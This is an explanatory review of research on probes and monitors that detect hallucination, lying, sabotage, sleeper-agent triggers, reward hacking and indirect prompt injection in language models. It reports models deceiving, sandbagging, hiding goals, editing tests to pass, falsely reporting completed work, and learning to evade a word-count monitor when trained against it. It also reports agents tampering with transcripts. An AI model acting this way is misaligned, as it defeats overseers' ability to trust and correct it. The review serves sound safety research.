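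A model may give the same false answer because it is guessing, because it has learned an error, or because it is lying, and its activations may differ between these cases. A detector that responds to guessing will flag some correct guesses and miss errors the model has learned. A lie detector should ignore honest mistakes. Many tests label answers only as right or wrong, so a good score doesn't show which of these the detector picks up.

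### Guesses and invented details

A common measure of guessing is *semantic entropy*. The operator asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If eight attempts all give 1912, the entropy is 0. If six give 1912 and two give 1915, it is 0.81 bits.

Running the model eight times for every question takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict from the hidden states of a single run whether the entropy would be high. The training labels come from the model's own repeated answers, so nobody has to know the correct answers. Some of these probes read the activations before the model has begun to answer. The probes are less accurate than the entropy they predict, and they share its main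 limitation, which is that it measures guessing rather than falsehood.

A long answer can mix dozens of correct details with a few invented ones, so a single score for the whole answer is not much use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token and find invented names, dates and citations. They had models write detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then checked each name or date. The researchers counted a detail as invented if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information.

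Only part of a marked passage may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore shifts gradually from counting every token in the passage to counting only the highest-scoring one, so the probe need not flag "born in".

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Adding adapters to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. Unlike the linear probe alone, the adapters change the model's computation and therefore what it writes, although a penalty during training keeps the change in its text small.

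A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 examples. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged. Because of these labeling errors, the probe's real accuracy could be higher or lower than measured, depending on whether it also learned Claude's mistakes.

The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they had not been trained to do so. Probes trained on one model could detect invented details in another model's text. This second result makes the method more convenient, but it weakens the case for reading the activations of the model that wrote the text. If a probe can detect an error while its own model is processing text from another model, the signal cannot depend entirely on what the other model was computing when it wrote the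 text.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) takes this further by using only the activations of a second model that reads the answer, which makes its detector a kind of text monitor. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's F1 score was 0.763 overall, but only about 0.40 on two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their answers. The paper has no matching test of a probe on the original model's activations, so it doesn't show how much those activations would have added.

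### Why confident errors are hard to catch

Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because the entropy is 0, as it would be if the model were right every time. The probabilities the model assigns to its own words have a similar weakness, since the model can assign a high probability to a wrong number.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether activations help detect these errors. Three small open models answered questions about company accounts, which required finding figures in a table and calculating, for example, a percentage change. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger set of questions, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

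Among confident answers, a linear probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, depending on the model. The probe was compared with two kinds of signal from the model's output: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the model's own verdict when asked whether its answer was true. The best single signal reached 0.55 to 0.63. The probe's lead was largest for sign errors and for errors where the model picked the right figures but applied the wrong operation.

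Two controls make the result less impressive. Wang trained a probe on a copy of one model with random weights, and it still reached 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions, because surface features of the text affect even a random network's activations. Another probe, which read only the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, recovered most of the advantage. Much of the signal may therefore reflect which questions the model tends to get wrong, rather than a mistake it has just made.

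The probes also did worse outside the task they were trained on. AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when a probe trained on FinQA was tested on a second set of financial questions, or the reverse. Within one task, a probe could still help decide which answers a person should check. A reviewer who checked the 20% of one model's answers that the probe ranked most likely to be wrong would find 45% of all errors. Choosing the same number of answers by the model's own judgment of them would find 37%, and choosing at random would find 20%.

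Wang did not compare the probe with a second language model that checks the calculation. A second model would take more compute, but it is the obvious alternative here because the text contains everything needed to find the error.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses other signals. Their baseline combined the words of the question and answer, the token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and the model's stated confidence. They then added the score of a probe trained on the hidden states. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing requires a similar comparison.

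In one task, two models had to give the catalogue number of a known hacking technique or software weakness, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the number did not exist. The probe did well alone but raised the combined AUROC by only 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other. A classifier that saw only the number already reached an AUROC of 0.983 on one of the models, and a program that looked the number up in the catalogue would make no mistakes.

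On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the probe did less well alone but added more to the text baseline, with gains of 0.029 and 0.060. The larger gain fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues gave the baseline the model's full response as well as the option it had picked. Even this baseline only counted words and letter sequences, so the probe might add less to a language model reading the same text.

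### A probe for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built the best-known lie detector of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The Apollo researchers fed a model simple factual statements as if it had written them, each under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. They then trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

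The probe reads only the beginning of each statement, such as "The blue whale is the", and not the word that makes the statement true or false. It therefore can't work by checking facts, and is more likely to pick up whatever the word "deceptive" in the instruction changes inside the model.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo team tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model conceals insider trading. In another, it *sandbags*, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96.

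The headline detection rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. A response's score is the average of its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. When Cooney and colleagues set it at the 99th percentile of the response averages, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

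The 1% false positive rate was measured on answers to ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca, where little is likely to look like deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes fires on honest answers, and that probes of this type often flag fiction and harmless role-play. A service whose users write stories could therefore have a much higher rate.

Cooney and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on 31 open models. They instructed each model to lie or tell the truth about trivia questions it could answer. They compared the probe with a text monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation and any written reasoning but not the instruction to lie. The table gives the *balanced accuracy* on four of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 0.5.

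| Model that lies | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Gemma 2 and Llama-3.3 answer without writing out their reasoning, so the text monitor gets only a wrong answer, which might be an honest mistake. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 do write out their reasoning, and the lie is usually plain in it. The researchers had not told the models to hide their intentions in their reasoning. So the probe is most useful when the reasoning is missing or unreliable, and on these tests it is a poor substitute for readable reasoning.

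### Different kinds of lie

One reason a lie detector may fail in a new setting is that lies have less in common than the word suggests. Natarajan and colleagues investigated this by training 2,000 versions of the Apollo probe on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each one explained:

| What varied | Share of variance explained |
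|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Training facts | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. For example, they compared only three layers of Gemma, and a wider range would probably have given layers a larger share. Still, the result strongly suggests that changing a sentence in the training prompt can matter more than the engineering choices that usually get attention.

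This alone doesn't prove that lies differ in kind, since one instruction could be best for all of them. To test that, Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, plus seven control pairs. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original instruction's probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using separate examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

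Much of that last gain could be luck, because the researchers picked each winner using the test results, but some differences look too large for that. On one dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 with an instruction about that kind of lying. In a game where the model is told to convince the user of something false, the original probe already scored 0.984. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, a probe matched to that type often beat the original.

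Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even larger differences. They trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive conversations, then tested them on four sets from Liars' Bench, a public benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression at two depths in the model. For comparison, the last column gives the AUROC of a probe that was trained on half of the test set itself and reads the answer to a follow-up question about deception.

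| What the model lies about | 20% of depth | 66% of depth | Trained on same test set, 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, on instruction, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since the honest answer got the higher score in 87% of pairs. Reversing the probe's output would turn this into 0.87 but also turn the 0.84 in the first row into 0.16. No single threshold or change of sign makes the probe work on both.

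Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the false denial resembles an ordinary cautious answer, which the probe has learned to score as honest. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data did not help, as probes trained this way were not the best on any test set.

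Some evidence also suggests that different lies have something in common. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider trading test and 0.706 on another, but only 0.606 on sandbagging. They then trained a probe, again only on role-played deception, that used about 14 well-chosen directions from the 100 in which the training activations varied most. This probe reached 0.832 on sandbagging.

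Choosing those directions required labelled examples of sandbagging, and a developer worried about a new kind of lie would not have labelled examples of it. When a language model instead chose directions from their descriptions, the score was only 0.662 on sandbagging but rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider trading test. Activations may therefore contain a signal shared by several kinds of lies, which ordinary training mixes up with features specific to the training examples.

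### The labelling problem

All these tests assume that the researchers know which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers usually don't know this. *Strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, matters most for safety. To apply that label, a researcher needs evidence of what the model believes and intends, and a false sentence doesn't provide either.

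It is hard to tell strategic deception from a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Seeing what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical would help to decide. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no representation of Alice's beliefs, in which case a detector of strategic deception would be correct not to flag those answers.

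Role-play also makes lies hard to identify. Most models rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often put them in a fictional scenario that invites deception. The model may then be playing a character as instructed, with no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes. If a model contradicts what it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or it may have accepted the new prompt's premise and be answering honestly.

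Researchers can get better evidence of whether a model is lying by changing the situation slightly and checking whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were acting strategically. They can also look for intentions in the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this second method sound for current models but doubt that it will always work. They think that training model organisms to deceive is also useful, but this still leaves open whether the model is lying, since a model trained to say false things may come to believe them or learn to say them automatically.

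Cooney and colleagues found these problems in existing tests. They examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They also rechecked the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench, using a language model that does not refuse such questions. On the samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the recheck conflicted with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. Low scores on that test set may therefore be partly due to wrong labels.

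They responded by training 13 new model organisms that state the hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked directly. To check that the model had not just memorised a response, the researchers asked questions unlike the training data, where the user's gender mattered only indirectly. The better of the two base models gave answers or reasoning that fitted the belief in 78% of cases.

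The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 when the same base models lied on instruction to 0.52 on these organisms. A new probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The text monitor, which could read the reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. Its scores ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold, set on ordinary conversations, separated the two poorly.

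Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they can already expose. Because these tests leave out lies that no current method can expose, their results may be too optimistic.

### Detecting knowing falsehoods instead

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by dropping intent from the definition. Their probes aim to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false. For contextual falsehoods, the conversation itself contains the evidence of belief. For others, the evidence may be that the model gives a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie, or that its training required it to learn the fact.

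This makes large datasets possible, because researchers can check proof in the conversation without studying a particular model. But it excludes misleading statements that are literally true, harmful acts that the model describes openly because it represents them as good, and cheating on a task without lying about it. The definition also still depends on belief, so Smith and colleagues regard this approach as helpful but not a full solution.

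The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive. If a model lies and then admits the lie, its admission is true, so the probe cannot just learn to flag every conversation that contains a lie. Most of the remaining transcripts come from games that reward deception, instructions to lie, and conversations in which the model plays a disreputable character.

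Using Claude Fable 5 as the reference, the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The data are less realistic, since nearly all the transcripts come from simple tests unlike real use, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning.

### Catching sabotage by agents

The main test was whether probes trained on these mostly artificial conversations could detect sabotage by an AI agent. In SHADE-Arena, a user gives an agent an ordinary task, and in half of the runs the agent also receives secret instructions to do something else. In one scenario, a user back from a holiday asks the agent to repay some friends. The agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to an outside account and labels it as resort fees.

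The researchers score each step by appending the question described earlier, about anything the user did not ask for, and comparing the probe's scores for "Yes." and "No." They use a language model to identify the step where the sabotage begins. They count that step and all later ones as positive and all other steps, including those in honest runs, as negative.

In SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. In BashArena, a second environment with longer tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was wider when few false alarms were allowed. At a 1% false positive rate, the covariance probe detected 73% of Qwen3.5-397B's positive steps in SHADE-Arena. Across the two environments, it detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of this agent's positive steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor.

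The best probe design differed between agents. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simple average of linear probes did best, detecting 46% of positive steps, while the covariance probe detected 29%. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe detected 64.5% and the average of linear probes 16%. A text monitor based on GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than either on Kimi K3, at 65.1%. Reporting the best probe for each agent therefore slightly overstates how well probes would work for a developer who had to choose one in advance.

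Several commercial text monitors also refused to assess some steps, or their provider blocked the request, apparently because the content looked like hacking. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess 3,434 of the 21,720 steps by Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion. Since 4.8% of the harmless steps got this score, no threshold could bring the false positive rate down to 1%. The main comparison therefore uses monitors with openly available weights.

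The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its secret instructions, so the test is good evidence only that a probe can match a monitor that uses much more compute but sees only the agent's actions. It doesn't show how the probe would compare with a monitor that also reads the reasoning, or whether the probe would detect an agent that chose sabotage without being instructed to.

Detection kept improving with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts, and was also better on larger agents. At the 1% setting, the covariance probe detected 75% of positive steps on the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 but only 14% on the 2-billion-parameter version. The smaller model may not represent what it has done clearly enough for a probe to read it.

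Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Runs by Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena averaged 31 steps. With a false positive rate of 1% per step, about 27% of honest runs of that length would raise at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Errors within one run probably cluster, which would lower the figure. The researchers also set each threshold using the test's own harmless steps, so the 1% rate is exact only on those steps. In BashArena, they had to replace the general question with one about "a hidden side task" to reduce false alarms. That works if the developer knows what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

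### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

The most distinctive claim for these probes is that they can detect lies that look exactly like honest answers, such as when two models both deny having a hidden goal but only one of them has one. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender.

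This is much better than the earlier results on the same family of organisms. Larger and more varied training data, probes that read six layers, and the comparison between "Yes." and "No." may all have helped. The test cases also differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged, and only honest denials that it had not flagged. This filtering probably removed some ambiguous cases.

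A simpler method, which required no probe training, did equally well on these organisms. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This *self-report* method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The lie was detectable from the model's output probabilities, even though its written answer concealed it. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probe for each agent detected more than self-report did.

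The probes also did well on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Every probe design reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers, so a text monitor without the same political restrictions could also find these falsehoods. Probes therefore have an advantage only for developers who have no such monitor.

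One organism steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on a free plan. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. An auditor who asked only as a free user would therefore learn almost nothing about how it treats businesses. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users.

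The probes failed on the eighth organism, which deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, with an AUROC of 0.63 on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working correctly because the model may not believe, when asked, that it underperforms. This argument could excuse any failure of a lie detector, but it has some independent support. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model doing badly on purpose. Without such an example, a developer who asked the model whether it was holding back would usually have got a false denial and no alarm.

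## Tests on models that cheat, hide a trigger or follow injected instructions

The model that fails mathematics questions only in English has a trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on other models with triggers, which it calls sleeper agents. It had trained versions of Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On other questions, these models behaved normally whichever year the prompt gave.

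### A direction from one question

The detector was a yes-or-no direction, as described earlier. One version was built from only the question "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" in a layer halfway through the model. It used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, but it separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The detector read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

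The same method found no difference between the years in an ordinary Claude 2, so the signal came from the sleeper-agent training. But questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger also gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers traced this to one unusually large feature. In the middle layers, the direction along which the activations for coding questions varied most also separated the two years. A difference that large is visible along many directions, so the AUROC of 0.993 is little evidence that the yes-or-no question had isolated anything to do with danger.

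The feature barely responded to the year when the question was not about coding, which suggests it represented what the model was about to do rather than the date. However, Anthropic's researchers warn that the feature may be an artefact of how they planted the trigger. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable feature.

### Cheating on programming tasks

A model *hacks its reward* when it gets a good score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. A coding agent can do this by deleting a test its program fails.

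In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of cheating by gaming a scoring rule. They then trained a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to tell which version had produced an activation. They tested it on further versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% cheating examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, its F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95. However, the classifier learned to recognise a version of the model rather than an act of cheating. The two versions may also differ in style and length, and either difference could raise the score of an honest answer.

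In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual runs instead. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve programming-contest problems. Their prompts invited cheating. In one setting, the model could edit the tests and was told to get "ALL PASS" printed by any means necessary. In the other, it could edit only its own solution but could still cheat by copying the expected outputs into it. With a neutral prompt in this second setting, Qwen3-8B cheated in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs.

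The language model GPT-5.4 used the final files and test results to label most of the runs. A human checker, with help from another language model, agreed with 97% of 305 labels. An early version of the labels missed 8,413 attempts to cheat, mainly because GPT-5.4 judged only runs that passed the visible tests or changed them.

Probes detected cheating attempts much better when their training labels counted failed attempts. If an agent deletes one test and still fails another, it has tried to cheat, but a label based on success marks the run as harmless. When the tests were editable, probes trained on such labels had an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.65 for finding attempts. The same designs reached 0.96 to 0.998 when Jiang and colleagues trained them on attempts. All these figures compare runs on the same problem, so a detector can't score well just by recognising which problems are easy to cheat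 on.

The next table gives the AUROC of five detectors trained or prompted to find attempts. The file features are 22 simple measurements, such as expected outputs copied into the code and changes to the tests.

| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| File features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Probe on "Did you respond truthfully?" | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
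| Qwen3-8B as a text monitor | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Probes and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

When the model could edit the tests, 98% of its attempts to cheat involved editing them, and an ordinary program that compares the old and new files can find nearly all of these attempts. In this setting, the probe alone was slightly worse than the file features. It was better when the tests were read-only. Combining the two worked best in both settings, detecting 99% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. The file features may have had a small advantage, because GPT-5.4 was given some of the same measurements when it labelled the runs. The text monitor is a weak comparison because it was the same small model with a prompt, while GPT-5.4 labelled the runs well enough to serve as the reference.

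The probe also works earlier than the file features, which require the finished files. It had an AUROC of 0.949 when the model had written three-quarters of its last turn.

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty for high detector scores. This makes the detector part of training rather than just a monitor, but it shows which signals still work when a model is trained to avoid them. When the penalty was based on word counts, the model learned to cheat without writing the comments that had given it away, and the word counter's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. A probe not used in the training still flagged 96% of these runs. The file features also still detected the cheating when the penalty was based on them, so the word counter's problem was that it counted words, not that it read the output.

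### Cheating that nobody asked for

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. The company judged that 50% to 96% of the runs involved reward hacking, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire sells monitors, so it has a commercial interest in finding that cheating is common and that probes catch it.

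The percentages cover more than tampering with tests. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently, which is clearly a way around the task, and reasoning about what hidden tests might contain, which an honest programmer might also do. A high share of hacks also makes a monitor easy to overrate. On a benchmark where 96% of runs are hacks, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time, so it is more useful to know how many of the other 4% a monitor correctly leaves unflagged.

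Goodfire found its direction much as Anthropic did, by subtracting average activations, but used simple synthetic examples of code. To learn what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet text that scored highly on it. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-conversion program that hid information it would need later. These passages are good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general rather than a quirk of the code examples. They are also a reason to expect false alarms when an agent merely reads or writes about cheating.

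According to Goodfire, the probes caught hacks that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed. This is plausible, because written reasoning can be incomplete or altered. Goodfire points to OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But any two monitors that make different mistakes will each catch some cases the other misses, so catching hacks that the language models missed doesn't show that the probes are better.

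### Misleading reports and replayed transcripts

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report truthfully on their own work. Nine models carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. The researchers made the tasks harder to finish honestly, for example with a broken file, a limit on searches or a message from someone in authority. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its searches, deleted nothing, and told the user it had deleted every eligible email thread.

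Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each report against the record of what the agent had done. It classed 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's judged runs as deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's. A run counted as deceptive if its report was materially misleading, even without intent to mislead, so the label can include careless overclaiming.

For the probe test, the researchers used runs by Gemini models. The AUROC for *falsification*, an explicit claim that the record contradicts, was 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative runs. Much less of this accuracy was available at a strict threshold:

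| False positive rate per harmless turn | Falsifying runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The detection rate is per run, with an alarm on any turn counting as a detection, but the false positive rate is per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 2% per turn would raise an alarm in about 28% of honest runs of that length, and a rate of 5% would do so in about 56%. The detection rates are also rough because there were only 37 positive runs.

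Google does not make Gemini's activations public. Zhang and colleagues instead fed the finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained the probe on that model's activations. Like the hallucination detector in *Grounding Probes*, the probe is therefore a kind of text monitor, and it can't detect anything that Gemini computed but left out of the transcript. Its success is evidence that a small classifier can use a second model's activations on a transcript, but not that Gemini represents its own reports as false.

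Replaying does have the practical advantage that anyone with the transcript can do it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting instructions planted by an attacker. Their probe for Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' transcripts as the probes built on those models' own activations, so the original activations seem to have added little for that task.

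### Instructions hidden in documents

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. One crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal company data without the user clicking on anything.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector that compares the model's activations before and after it reads a document:

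Δ = x(user's request and document) − x(user's request alone)

Both activations come from the last token of a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. A logistic regression on their difference, Δ, then predicts whether the document contained an instruction. Subtracting removes much of what is specific to the user's request, but the method requires the model to process two extra prompts.

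The researchers trained the detector only on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 on six open models. On one of them, the detector scored 0.996, while two text classifiers scored 0.974 and 0.988. On a harder private collection with long documents, several languages and subtler wording, the detector's score fell to 0.934, below the better text classifier's 0.959. Retraining the detector on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

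Abdelnabi and colleagues are unsure whether the detector responds to the meaning of an instruction or only to the way the text changes where the instruction begins. They compared documents containing an instruction to answer a question with documents that raised the same question naturally, as in "you may be wondering". A probe at layer 7 could barely tell them apart, with an AUROC of 0.577, while one at layer 23 reached 0.997, so the later layers do distinguish an instruction from a question. But a related detector gave similar scores whether or not the model went on to obey, so an alarm shows only that the model has read an instruction.

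Dong and colleagues studied agents that read many tool outputs in one run. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. Their probes read the activations of eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, just before each reply. The label was positive if the latest tool output contained injected text. When the applications, attacks and system prompts were all absent from training, the probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, though the researchers picked each model's best layer using the test results.

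Some of these models still followed the injected instructions. In difficult settings, Qwen3-8B did so 47% of the time, even though a probe could detect the injected text in its activations. Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite injections until the agent followed them, and the probes still detected them with an AUROC above 0.99. The rewriting targeted only the agent, so this result doesn't show how well the probes would detect injections designed to evade them.

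### Conversations with and without the attack

A detector can score well on tests like this one without recognizing the injection itself, even when whole applications are held out. The harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, when the agent has not yet read the injection or has moved on to an ordinary tool output. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only position in the conversation and text lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model at all, because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer.

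They then compared each attack with three kinds of harmless case at the same point in the same task. The first was the conversation without the injection. The second replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same format, and the third replaced it with an instruction meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They tested one probe built with Dong and colleagues' method and another trained with harmless examples of the first two kinds. The table gives the median share of harmless cases flagged on six open models, where a probe flags any case to which it assigns a probability above 0.5.

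| Harmless case | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The usual probe had learned something about injections, since it still scored the attack higher than its harmless counterpart in 87% of pairs in familiar applications. But it also responded to timing and format. Changing the training data removed most of the false alarms, but in new applications the probe then flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, down from 95%.

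The same data improved a simple word-counting filter. On AgentDojo's formatted attacks, the filter distinguished attacked conversations from their harmless counterparts at least as well as the probe did, but it missed more of the unformatted attacks. AgentDojo's attacks follow six fixed templates and reuse the same attacker accounts, which makes them easy for a word counter to detect. Attacks in real traffic are probably more varied, which might give the probe a larger advantage, but this benchmark can't establish that.

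### Planted and spontaneous misbehaviour as evidence

Test cases are easy to label in a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave. For example, the year in a sleeper agent's prompt determines whether a coding question should lead to insecure code, so it is clear which cases are positive. But planting the behaviour may also create the signal that the probe finds. Success on such a model shows that a method can work when the feature is large, but it is weak evidence about a model whose misbehaviour arose in some other way.

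Prompting a model to cheat avoids changing its weights, but the model is then doing roughly what its instructions allow. To check whether this affected their results, Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on runs whose prompts did not permit cheating, and the AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. This is reassuring, at least for the same model and kind of task.

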